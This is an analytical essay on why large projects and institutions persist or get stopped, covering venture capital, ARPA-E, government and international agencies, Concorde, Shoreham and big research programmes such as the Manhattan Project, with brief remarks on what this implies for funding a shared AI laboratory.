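The more rounds of funding an American venture capital firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end an investment, even though expected returns fell from round to round. Guler (2007) reported this in *Throwing good money after bad?*, which combined a qualitative study of how these firms decide with data on their investments from 1989 to 2004. Venture capital firms are supposed to be good at stopping, because they pay new companies in rounds, have a strong interest in profit, and can refuse the next payment.

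The falling returns matter because a good investor would also stop less often in later rounds, after dropping the worst companies early. But they are not conclusive, because investors pay more for a share of a company that has already proved itself, and their return can fall while the company's prospects improve. A lower return may also still be worth having, so a stronger test would compare the expected return on the next payment with what the investor could earn elsewhere.

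Guler's explanation for the persistence is mostly social. Partners in a firm have to get along with each other, and co-investors and the fund's own investors also put pressure on the firm. Firms use committees and shared investments partly to correct individual bias, but these can create new reasons not to stop. In Europe, *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* followed 1,060 investments in 684 technology companies and found a strong tendency to escalate among domestic investors. The study set out to test whether emotional, social and institutional ties make domestic investors behave differently from investors based abroad.

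Some firms are nonetheless much more willing to stop than others. Guler (2018), in *Pulling the Plug*, found that these differences help explain why some venture capital firms perform better in the long run. But better firms may be better at everything, including stopping, so this does not show that a firm could improve its results just by cancelling more.

Public research funders usually intervene very little after making a grant. But staff at the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, can abandon, reduce or expand a project, changing both its budget and its timetable (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020, *Know when to fold 'em*). A manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress, according to *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* in Physics Today.

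The agency's structure makes these powers easier to use. Each ARPA-E programme has a narrow scope, a limited duration and no permanent staff, according to a 2017 assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Programme directors serve renewable three-year terms, so they are less likely than career officials to spend decades defending one line of research.

ARPA-E's managers also seem willing to take risks. In a separate study of how the agency selects projects, Goldstein and Kearney found that they tend to fund proposals that divide expert reviewers, without a significant loss in short-term performance. A funder that can stop a project early can afford more of these bets, because each failure costs less.

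It is much harder to establish whether the managers stop the right projects, because nobody can see what a terminated project would have achieved. The agency could find out by taking some of the projects it was about to end and continuing a random half of them, though it would be paying for work that its own staff thought was failing.

Stopping a project is also easier at ARPA-E than in a threshold commitment, because a director who ends one project can give the money to another, much as a manager at a mature drug company can. An alignment programme that funded twenty approaches could do the same, but a laboratory built around one enormous training run would have to shut down most of its work if it ended that run.

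### Whether government agencies die

Closing a whole institution is a bigger step, and political scientists have disagreed about how often it happens. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman traced 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them (85%) still existed in 1973. He counted an organisation as surviving if it was still a recognisable unit, even if its work had changed.

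David Lewis reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), finding that 62% of the US agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997.

Much of the disagreement comes from which organisations the two studies counted. Suppose half of all new agencies close within ten years and the other half last for ever. A researcher who starts with agencies more than ten years old will conclude that agencies never die, while one who follows them from creation will conclude that half of them do. Kaufman started with organisations that had survived to 1923. He also compared two dates, so he did not count the deaths of agencies that opened and closed between them, such as the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men on public works from 1933 to 1942. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his figure includes those that closed young.

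Reorganisations make closures harder to count. In July 2025 the State Department took over the remaining programmes of the US Agency for International Development, which had run most American foreign aid since 1961. This would count as a closure in a dataset of agencies, but as a large cut and a transfer in a dataset of activities.

Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of closure. Agencies were more likely to be closed when opponents of the politicians who had created them came to power. This is good evidence that outsiders can close an agency, but weaker evidence that they close the right ones. A new government may close an agency that works well, or keep one that is failing, depending on whether it likes the agency's purpose.

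An agency can also last a long time without having failed or escaped control. The US weather service dates from 1870 and has lasted because people still need forecasts. Other agencies may have lasted because a legislature reviewed them every year and chose to keep them. To test for entrenchment, a researcher would need to identify agencies whose original justification had failed and count how many closed. Neither Kaufman nor Lewis did this, so their survival rates do not measure how well governments respond to bad news.

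### International organisations that close, fade or lose members

Many international organisations close, even though that looks harder to do when several governments have to agree. In *Death of international organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni followed intergovernmental organisations from 1815 to 2015 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist. In a later article, *What kills international organisations?*, she found that organisations were more likely to end if they were young, had few members or lacked a strong central structure. Outside shocks, such as wars, were a leading immediate cause.

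These patterns may partly reflect usefulness, since an organisation that does valuable work tends to attract members and build up a secretariat, and its usefulness would probably help it last longer whatever its size. But size could also protect an organisation that no longer does anything valuable, because more governments have officials, contracts or prestige invested in it. Survival figures cannot separate these two explanations. If wars end more organisations than poor performance does, a high death rate is also weak evidence of how well members correct their mistakes.

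An organisation can also stop doing useful work without closing. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) assessed whether international economic organisations were active, not just whether they legally existed. About 52% were functioning, about 10% were dead, and the other 38% were what she called zombies, which still operated but made little or no progress on their mandates. Organisations were more likely to remain active if their staff had some autonomy and if they could attract talented people, which depends partly on whether the headquarters is in a city where such people want to live.

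Gray's zombie organisations come closer to entrenchment than anything in the survival figures, but they are not identical to it. An organisation may be so cheap that its members have no reason to bother closing it, and they may want a forum they can revive later. Most zombies also cost far less than a frontier AI laboratory would. A government that pays a small annual fee to an inactive secretariat might scrutinise a bill for billions much more closely.

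Her finding about staff complicates the design of new institutions, because autonomy seems to help keep an organisation active but can also make it harder for its members to control. An AI laboratory under close political supervision might be easier to stop, but also less likely to produce work worth continuing.

Members can often leave an organisation even if they cannot close it. In January 2026 the United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), a year after giving notice, and President Trump ordered it to leave 66 other international bodies. Trump made the WHO decision on the first day of his new presidency, which fits Lewis's finding that a change of government puts institutions at risk.

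Leaving an international organisation has a different effect from closing it. The departing country saves its own contributions, and the remaining members must decide whether to pay more or accept a smaller organisation. The largest such case was the United States leaving the WHO, because it was the biggest contributor. The WHO's members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and agreed to raise their own fees, and the organisation carried on.

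A health organisation can still do useful work with four-fifths of its planned budget. A threshold commitment might fail at that level of funding, so if one large member left, it could end an AI laboratory that the other members still wanted. Leicht's irrecoverable contributions would prevent this, but only by removing the option to withdraw.

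## Concorde and the Shoreham nuclear plant

Governments can usually leave an international organisation by giving notice. Britain found it much harder to leave Concorde, the supersonic airliner that it developed with France from 1962. For a decade, British ministers considered cancelling the aircraft, but they never did. The British Cabinet papers, which stayed closed for thirty years, mostly point to reasons other than the money already spent, although continuing a project because of past spending is now often called the "Concorde fallacy".

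### A treaty with no way out

In March 1959 a committee of British officials, engineers and aircraft firms recommended building a supersonic airliner. Nick Gardner, a government cost estimator who worked on the project, recalled in Owen (2002), *Concorde*, that the committee had expected development to cost £75–95 million and airlines to buy 150 to 500 aircraft. As far as he remembered, the committee included no economists.

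That June the Minister of Supply, Aubrey Jones, suggested a joint project to the French. He later explained that he was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it would find a joint project harder to cancel. He also wanted Britain to work more closely with Europe. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) attributes the eventual agreement to the fact that in 1961 the United States proved unwilling to become a partner and Britain decided to apply to join the Common Market.

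By November 1962 the estimated development cost had risen to £150 million. R. A. Butler, who chaired the Cabinet committee on the project, warned this estimate could be wrong by at least £20 million and was more likely to rise than fall. He expected sales of "substantially less than 170", and most of his committee thought the economic return could not justify the project. The manufacturers wanted the government to pay almost all the development costs. The state airline BOAC would have preferred to wait and see which supersonic aircraft turned out best. According to Peter Baldwin, who was in the Cabinet secretariat, the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying he would not let de Gaulle do it alone.

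Cabinet papers show that the Treasury did appraise Concorde, although Watkins's *The Concorde Supersonic Transport* says it never did. Treasury officials reviewed the cost figures and helped to write six reports for Butler's committee, and the Treasury minister Henry Brooke told the committee that the aircraft was not commercially viable. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) reports from the archives that Treasury officials had already concluded that costs were certain to rise and that Concorde could not compete profitably with ordinary jets. The Treasury was weak because its colleagues in government were willing to overrule it for the sake of foreign policy and industrial prestige, and a better forecast would probably not have changed their minds.

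Britain and France signed the treaty on 29 November 1962. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles. They divide the work, costs and sales equally and set up a committee of officials to supervise progress. They contain no cost ceiling, no point at which the governments had to reapprove the project, and no exit clause. The commitment had grown during drafting. In July the draft covered only further feasibility studies, for which the Treasury had set a limit of £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and by the end of the month producing one too.

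The British and French governments deliberately left an exit clause out of the Concorde treaty. Peter Thorneycroft had negotiated most of the treaty for Britain. He told Christopher Benjamin, an official who had worked in his office, that one could not begin such a large project with the French by assuming it would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British had wanted to hold the French to the project because the French usually backed out.

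On the day of the signing, the Minister of Aviation, Julian Amery, told Parliament that Britain's share would be £75–85 million. According to Hansard (1962), the official record of debates, a sceptical member of his own party pointed out that the Seaslug missile had cost £40 million against an estimate of £1.5 million, and Thunderbird £50 million against £2.5 million. Amery replied that the Concorde figures were the most realistic that months of research could produce, and another member said that the same had been true of the earlier estimates.

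### How the estimates grew

| Date | Estimate for both countries | Prices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1959 | £75–95 million for development | 1959 | Gardner, in Owen |
| November 1962 | £150 million, give or take at least £20 million, for development and tooling | 1962 | Butler, in Owen |
| June 1966 | about £500 million for development, including contingencies | 1966 | Cabinet Secretary, in Owen |
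| July 1967 | £550–600 million for development | 1967 | Cabinet Secretary, in Owen |
| 1973 | £1,065 million for development | mixed | Watkins |
| Final | over £1,700 million of public money | as spent | Owen |

The first four estimates have no stated price base, so each is assumed to be in the prices of the year it was made. The 1966 figure is twice the British share, which was £250 million.

Watkins attributes about a third of the increase in Concorde's cost between 1962 and 1973 to inflation, a fifth to errors in the original estimates and another third to extra development work. Without inflation, the cost was about £765 million, compared with an original estimate of around £160 million. That is an overrun of about 380% in constant prices, far above the average for any type of project in Flyvbjerg's database.

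Some popular comparisons exaggerate even this. *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019), on a British government history site, compares an original estimate of £70 million with a cost of over £1.3 billion. The estimate is lower than Britain's half share in 1962, while the cost is too large to be Britain's share alone. The comparison is also not adjusted for inflation.

Much of the extra work came from problems that made each other worse. Gardner recalled that when the aircraft became heavier, it needed bigger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the wing, so the engineers added a bulge. The bulge increased air resistance, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a heavier structure to carry it, and then even bigger wheels. The engineers had to redesign the aircraft completely at least twice. Flyvbjerg and colleagues included similar chains of problems in their model of IT projects,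 although on Concorde the later problems also made the first one worse.

Concorde's manufacturer had a good forecast long before the project ended. In 1967 Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation wrote a paper that used the record of earlier aircraft to predict Concorde's weight, cost and schedule. The managing director at first told him to tear it up. Champion predicted a weight of 400,000 pounds, and the aircraft weighed 405,000. He predicted certification in 1974, which was two years too early, but said his cost estimates were far closer to the outcome than any others he knew of.

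### Labour's attempt to cancel

In October 1964 Britain's new Labour government announced that it wanted to "re-examine urgently" the Concorde project, which it privately meant to cancel. It had not consulted the French or even its own Minister of Aviation, Roy Jenkins. The government's lawyers then advised that France could sue in the International Court at The Hague and would win. *A treaty too far* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) describes how ministers discovered that the agreement was an international treaty rather than a commercial contract, so leaving might cost more than staying.

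Jenkins remembered a figure of £200 million for the damages. Denza, who had researched the question, explained that damages would have to cover France's losses from Britain's withdrawal. If France finished the aircraft alone, Britain would still pay about half the bill and France would get all the credit. In January 1965 the British government gave in and promised to honour the treaty.

Past spending was a minor consideration at this point. By June 1966, Britain had spent only about £40 million on Concorde, a fifth of the damages it feared. In April 1965 the same government had cancelled the TSR-2, a British military jet that Jenkins described as a much bigger and more advanced project than two other aircraft cancelled that year. If past spending had been the main obstacle to cancelling Concorde, the TSR-2 should have been hard to cancel too. Unlike Concorde, the TSR-2 had no French partner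 that could sue, and the government could buy an American replacement for it.

Cancelling the TSR-2 gave ministers another reason to keep Concorde. Jenkins warned the Cabinet that the British Aircraft Corporation might not survive losing both.

The legal threat may have been weaker than it looked. Jenkins later received strong but unverifiable hints that France would have accepted cancellation if Britain had held out a little longer. M. J. Michell, a former official, believed that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose in court. But Handel Davies, who spoke to his French counterpart at the time, was sure that French officials were ready to sue. Ministers had to act on the firm advice they had at the time.

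The Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, told the Prime Minister in 1966 that the economic case for withdrawing from Concorde was "stronger than ever", but that leaving could cost nearly as much as staying. He also wondered whether the French would mind stopping if they could blame Britain. The treaty made it risky to ask, because a government that admitted wanting to leave would weaken its position in any later dispute. Both governments could therefore have wanted to stop without either saying so. A year later Trend doubted that France would sue and suggested an independent review that might give both sides an excuse to drop the project.

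In January 1968 the British Cabinet compared the costs of three options. Finishing Concorde would take about another £200 million of public money. Cancelling at once could cost £250 million, made up of £200 million in damages and £50 million owed to British firms. Continuing until 1969, when technical failure might give Britain legal grounds to leave the project, would cost £150 million, including the payments to firms.

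On those figures, waiting was the cheapest course if Britain was certain to owe full damages. If the escape failed, Britain could still finish the aircraft for the same £200 million. But if France did not sue, cancelling at once would cost only £50 million. Cancelling at once therefore had the lower expected cost as long as the chance of full damages was below 50%, even if the 1969 escape was certain to work.

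Some ministers distrusted the calculation because they expected the remaining costs to rise, and they predicted that by 1969 someone would be sure to argue that a little more time and money could solve the technical problems. The escape did prove unreliable. In September 1968 the technology minister, Tony Benn, and his French counterpart agreed in writing to judge Concorde by its commercial prospects. But Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* reports that by the end of 1969 Britain took this to mean that poor prospects should end the project, while France did not.

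### The reviews of the 1970s

In 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology told their new Conservative minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that cancelling Concorde would save about £150 million and might even help exports, because skilled workers would move to other industries. Foreign Office officials thought cancellation would do little harm to the talks on joining the European Economic Community (EEC). Kelsey found that much of this advice never reached the Cabinet. In his own paper, Rippon said it was too early to judge the project and stressed its export earnings and the need to keep France friendly.

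Kelsey suggests the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, might have cancelled Concorde if he had seen the full advice. That is possible, but the Attorney General had put the damages at between £40 million and £230 million. The promised saving of £150 million was well within that range, so the advice would not have removed the legal risk.

Heath soon set up a think tank, the Central Policy Review Staff, to give the Cabinet independent advice. In November 1971 it called Concorde "a commercial disaster" that should never have been started, but recommended continuing for political reasons. The government had just rescued the engine maker Rolls-Royce from bankruptcy and was negotiating to join the EEC. There is therefore good archival evidence that the government continued in 1971 partly for diplomatic reasons, even though some officials had doubted their importance the year before.

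By 1967, sixteen airlines had reserved 74 Concordes, but the reservations did not oblige them to buy, and the head of the British Aircraft Corporation called them phoney orders. The forecast market disappeared in January 1973, when Pan American gave up its reservations. Other airlines followed, leaving only the British and French national airlines. By early 1974, British and French officials had agreed that Concorde was not commercially viable. Britain had hoped that this change of circumstances would let it leave the project.

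Labour returned to power that March, and its finance minister, Denis Healey, said the economic case for cancelling Concorde was overwhelming. A group of officials reported that the aircraft industry as a whole would hardly suffer. But Benn, now industry minister, fought to keep Concorde. Much of the work took place in Bristol, where he had his constituency. The test pilot Brian Trubshaw remembered a mass meeting there at which someone handed Benn a note saying his job depended on the workers. Jobs were therefore a strong political reason to continue in 1974, even though the officials' report had weakened the economic argument for saving them.

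Like Benn, a speaker in the House of Lords defended the project (Hansard, 1974). He noted that the two countries had worked together for eleven years, that 21,000 people in Britain were working on Concorde and that many of the parts already existed. "In view of all this," he could not believe that cancelling was right. Existing parts can be a sound reason to continue because they make an aircraft cheaper to finish, but the eleven years of past work could not be one.

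In June the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, asked his French counterpart, Jacques Chirac, how France would respond if Britain proposed abandoning Concorde. Chirac rejected the idea and wanted three more aircraft than the 16 already planned. In July Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to complete the 16 and build no more unless both governments later decided otherwise. The agreement finally put a limit on Britain's liability.

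### The final bill

Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew until 2003. No airline outside Britain and France bought one. The two national airlines ended up with seven each, and in 1979 the British government let British Airways write off what it had paid. The programme cost British taxpayers about £880 million.

David Henderson, a former chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, published a cost-benefit analysis in 1977 of Concorde and Britain's Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, a nuclear power programme. He estimated that the two programmes had lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. He called them two of the three worst civil investment decisions in history.

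The total combines the two projects, so it is little guide to the loss on Concorde alone. Any such estimate also depends heavily on the return the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5% a year, £1 spent in 1965 counts as £1.63 by 1975, and at 10% it counts as £2.59. Henderson measured the loss on each programme as a whole, so his figure can be used to judge the decision to build but not the later decisions to continue.

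Sakade argues that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty for leaving would have. Continuing cost £880 million and the lawyers feared a penalty of £200 million, but comparing the two is unfair. France could have claimed the extra cost of finishing alone, and Denza recalled that the estimated penalty rose as the aircraft became more expensive. Britain would have saved money if a court had fixed the damages early, or if France had stopped too, but it could not count on either.

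### Testing the "Concorde fallacy"

The biologists Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle drew the comparison with Concorde in 1976. They were criticising the idea that a parent should be less willing to desert its young after investing a lot in them. They argued that the decision should depend on how much more investment the young needed compared with starting again. They used Concorde as a familiar example to explain a point about evolution, and could not have read the Cabinet papers.

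The term "Concorde fallacy" confuses sunk costs with the costs of stopping a project. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, treat costs that arise only if a project stops as a separate factor in decisions to continue. Damages and cancellation charges are examples. A government that ignores sunk costs should still count these, because it can avoid them by continuing.

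The archives suggest that expected damages were the main reason for continuing in 1965, and a major one in 1966, 1968 and 1970. Prestige and diplomacy explain the 1962 decision, when almost nothing had been spent. Diplomacy was important again in 1971, and jobs and French opposition were important in 1974. Sunk costs may have influenced some individuals throughout. In 1964 the top official at the Ministry of Aviation told the Treasury that Concorde should have been stopped before so much money had gone into it, which suggests he thought it was too late to stop. But the papers do not show that the Cabinet continued at any of these dates mainly to avoid wasting the money already spent.

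Personal responsibility does not explain much either. Labour had not signed the treaty and tried to cancel Concorde within days of taking office, but still continued the project. Rippon fits the explanation better. He had been a junior aviation minister when Concorde began, and eight years later he kept unwelcome advice from the Cabinet. He may have been justifying an old decision, or he may have believed in the aircraft all along.

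The treaty could make it rational for Britain to continue with Concorde even though the aircraft was not worth finishing for the two countries combined. Damages would only have moved money from Britain to France. If both countries had agreed to stop, they would have saved nearly all the remaining spending, regardless of the treaty. In the soft budget constraint models, funders continue for a different reason, because the finished project is worth more than its remaining cost.

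Concorde was entrenched by 1973 at the latest, because the case for it had relied on a world market that no longer existed. It was also unaccountable in the sense used here. A senior official remembered British ministers reviewing it every three to six months. These reviews brought plenty of bad news, but ministers could not cancel the project without getting France's consent or risking a lawsuit. The supervising committee could only report and make proposals.

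### Shoreham and the four forces

The Long Island Lighting Company also took more than two decades to give up a failing project, though it had no foreign partner. In 1966 it announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, with an estimated cost of $75 million. Ross and Staw (1993) report in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* that the cost eventually passed $5 billion. US consumer prices rose nearly fourfold over the same period, so after adjusting for inflation the plant cost about seventeen times the first estimate. However, that estimate is a very early baseline, since it dates from the project's announcement.

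Ross and Staw studied Shoreham because most research on escalation had looked at individuals. Their theory groups the pressures to continue into four forces:

- Project forces come from the economics of the work, such as a distant payoff or a high cost of closing.
- Psychological forces affect the people in charge, who may want to justify their choice or recover what they have spent.
- Social forces come from rivals, supporters and others who are watching.
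- Organisational forces develop as jobs, departments and alliances come to depend on the project.

In this account, the forces act roughly in turn. Attractive forecasts get a project started. When results disappoint, psychological and social forces keep its leaders committed, and organisational forces can later sustain the project after it stops making economic sense. At Shoreham, the company began with the promise of cheap nuclear power. By the 1980s it had put so much money into the plant that writing it off would threaten the company's survival.

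After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, local opposition to Shoreham grew and the surrounding county refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the plant's owner agreed with New York State to abandon the plant, which had never begun commercial operation. In return, the state let the company raise electricity prices, so customers paid for much of the loss. The deal did not recover the money spent on the plant, but it made stopping affordable for the company, which had to make the decision. Wilson's 1974 agreement with France had a similar effect, though it limited Concorde instead of ending it.

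All four forces acted on Concorde, but in a different order. Social forces, namely national prestige and rivalry with France and the United States, came first, because the Cabinet approved the project without a convincing economic forecast. From 1964 the strongest force was the expected cost of leaving, which is a project force. Organisational forces were important by 1970, when a director in the government's Concorde division argued that cancelling would destroy the Filton factory near Bristol, and they grew stronger with the union campaign of 1974. Psychological forces are the hardest to place in time. Davies admitted that enthusiasm for the technical achievement may have clouded the engineers' judgement, including his own, but such enthusiasm is different from wanting to recover sunk costs.

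The four forces are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a timetable. They are also broad enough to fit almost any troubled project in hindsight. A stronger test would use the theory to predict which force will dominate next in projects still under way, and then check the prediction.

### What two notorious cases can prove

Researchers and journalists wrote about Concorde and Shoreham because they went so badly wrong, so the two cases cannot show how often large projects escalate, or how often a treaty keeps a bad one going. But they can disprove general claims. Concorde shows that a government can know a project is uneconomic, want to stop it and still continue for years, so better information is not always enough to end a bad project.

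The United States was also developing a supersonic airliner, for which Boeing had collected 122 reservations, more than Concorde ever had. Congress ended its funding in March 1971. The American government had no partner that could sue it, which fits the view that the treaty kept Concorde going. But the American project was also at an earlier stage and faced strong environmental opposition, so this comparison alone cannot establish that the treaty made the difference.

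The treaty is also the part of the Concorde case most relevant to a shared AI laboratory. If a departing member had to pay the others' extra cost of finishing, each overrun would give members a stronger reason to leave but also make leaving more expensive.

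## Four research programmes that began with one large bet

When Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty, engineers knew that aircraft could fly faster than sound. The doubts were about cost and customers. Sponsors of research often have a more basic doubt, because nobody knows whether the goal is achievable.

In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, Klein (1962) compared building a bridge with developing a fighter plane. Bridge engineers mostly use what they already know, while aircraft developers learn as they go. Of six American fighters that Klein and his colleagues at RAND studied, four ended up with different engines from the ones planned, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one kept both its planned technology and role.

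Klein thought developers could do much of this learning cheaply if they did it early. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5–15 million and greatly improved predictions about a design that could cost more than $150 million to develop. In almost all the outstanding programmes he examined, developers had started with a loose definition of what they wanted, tested crude hardware early and tried several approaches to the hard problems. His evidence was about fifty case studies, mostly military and not a random sample. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Frederic Scherer added that different uncertainties shrink at different rates. An early test may show that an engine runs but leave the cost of the finished aircraft uncertain.

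The sponsors of four well-known programmes fixed very different things at the start, and this affected what they could do when the evidence changed.

### The Manhattan Project

The US government committed itself in steps to building an atomic bomb during the Second World War, although the project has a reputation as a single enormous bet. A US commission recommended the project as a model for AI in 2024, according to Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. In October 1941 President Roosevelt told his science adviser Vannevar Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to begin production without asking again, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. That December, Bush put the cost of the next stage, including pilot plants, at four or five million dollars (Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military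 Purposes*). A year later he asked for about $400 million to build a bomb. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* concludes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project."

The project eventually cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's figure (Wellerstein, 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). American consumer prices rose by only about 10% between 1942 and 1945, so inflation explains little of the difference.

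Roosevelt set the goal, a bomb in time to affect the war, and left the method open. His officials knew too little to do much else. In October 1942 Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material each bomb would need. They told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

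Groves therefore paid for several methods at once. One set of plants separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium by two processes, while reactors elsewhere produced plutonium. At the Los Alamos laboratory, most of the bomb designers worked on a gun that would fire one piece of material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides.

If each method has a chance p of working, and the methods fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n methods works is

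1 − (1 − p)^n

If each method has a 50% chance of working, two methods give a 75% chance that at least one works, three give 88% and four give 94%. A fifth would add only three percentage points, and any extra method adds less if it shares a weakness with the others. Lenfle reports that RAND researchers in the 1950s also found that the value of extra approaches fell quickly beyond three or four.

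In the spring of 1944 the main methods all ran into trouble. Neither separation process was producing enough enriched uranium for a gun-type bomb. The first plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission five times as often as earlier samples, so in that design the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, took two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. Groves ordered a plant for a third separation process, which the project had rejected earlier, to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. The engineers had expected to choose the best process but ended up running all three in sequence.

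The implosion group was cheap insurance. All of Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's spending, while the uranium and plutonium plants took about 80% (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). The duplicate plants were much harder to justify. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959) recommends parallel approaches when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system, but these plants were full-sized factories. Groves built them because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first and he had no time to try one method after another.

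Almost nobody outside the project could object to its cost. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy". In February 1945 Under Secretary of War Patterson reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that Congress was growing restless about a project that employed 120,000 people for a purpose members of Congress could not officially learn. The War Department had refused to let Senator Truman's committee visit one site and had talked Congressman Albert Engel out of a visit. When Patterson asked a House subcommittee for more money, he disclosed that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, three times Bush's estimate, but declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee, which could hardly have judged the sum without knowing what the money was for, raised no objection.

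Secrecy also protected the project when its purpose changed. The Americans had begun the work because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never had a full production programme. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project continued with Japan as the target. Scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about this, but the people in charge never took their proposals seriously. The project was therefore entrenched by then, even if ending the war with Japan was a good new reason to continue. It was also unaccountable, since Congress could stop it but lacked the information to decide whether to.

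The project delivered bombs of both designs by August 1945. It clearly succeeded as engineering, but historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender and whether using them was right.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry fixed much more at the start. In 1982 it launched a ten-year programme to build a new generation of computers for AI, based on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The researchers planned to use logic at every level, from specially designed processors to finished applications. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the programme cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

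They could still change details, but they never reconsidered logic programming itself. Prolog, the logic language they began with, can go back and try another rule if the first leads nowhere. When they moved to machines with many processors working in parallel, they switched to a language that commits to the first rule whose conditions hold, as *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains. By 1989, specialists were telling the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the project had veered away from AI towards parallel processing and logic programming, which had begun as its methods and were now in effect its goals.

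The project did well by those goals. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it "an outstanding success". The machines had reached their target of 100 million logical inferences per second, and the researchers had written a large operating system entirely in their new language. Bibel, a German computer scientist, had shared the project's vision since 1979 and acknowledged that readers might think him biased. He also conceded that an economist would have to call the project a total failure so far, because its economic impact was probably close to zero.

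A New York Times article of June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, was more critical. It reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. This does not contradict Bibel's technical findings, because a benefit shortfall, like an overrun, depends on the baseline used to measure it. The project fell a little short of its research plan but far short of the thinking machines that the public had been led to expect.

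The special hardware was the riskiest part of the bet. Suppose a specialised machine would be ten times as fast as today's ordinary computers but would take five years to build. If ordinary computers double in speed every eighteen months, they will be about as fast as the specialised machine by the time it is finished. Bibel admitted ordinary machines might have caught up, though he believed specialised ones would win eventually. The government offered the software to anyone who wanted it, and a follow-on project adapted the language to ordinary computers.

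Bibel praised the Japanese for keeping their goals unchanged for so long. The New York Times saw this persistence as a liability, because the industry had moved in another direction since 1982. Computer makers were free to ignore the results and mostly did, but by then it was too late to redirect the research.

However, the ministry did not escalate its commitment. The follow-on lasted two years, and the research institute closed in March 1995, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*. The project trained hundreds of engineers and prompted rival programmes in America and Europe. Bibel expected an enormous economic payoff in the long run, but the leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks rather than logic programs.

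### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project kept to its ten-year schedule, but its aims changed and its budget shrank. The European Commission chose it and a graphene project from six proposals, and each of the two was to receive about €100 million a year for ten years. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had promised a computer simulation of the human brain. The project started in October 2013 with an expected cost of €1.19 billion and soon had 113 partner organisations, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). It ended in 2023 with a total budget of about €600 million, roughly half the expected cost.

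*Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023) reports that most participants were convinced from the start that nobody would simulate a whole human brain in ten years. The Commission's contract also differed considerably from the proposal that had won the competition, with more emphasis on databases and supercomputers and less on basic brain science.

Critics had much more influence over the Human Brain Project than over the Manhattan Project. The Human Brain Project's three-member executive committee decided to cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the main research programme. In July 2014, 154 neuroscientists wrote in an open letter to the Commission that it was "not a well-conceived or implemented project" (quoted in Science|Business, *Brainstorm*, 2014). They threatened a boycott, and more than 800 scientists eventually signed. The project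 could not easily ignore them because it depended on collaboration across Europe.

Markram agreed to mediation. A committee of 27 scientists, with two dissenters, sided with the critics "almost point by point" (Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*, 2015). The committee recommended restoring cognitive neuroscience and changing how the project was run (Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*). Before the mediators had finished, the project's board voted to dissolve the executive committee. A governing board of 22 members took over the executive committee's decisions (Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*).

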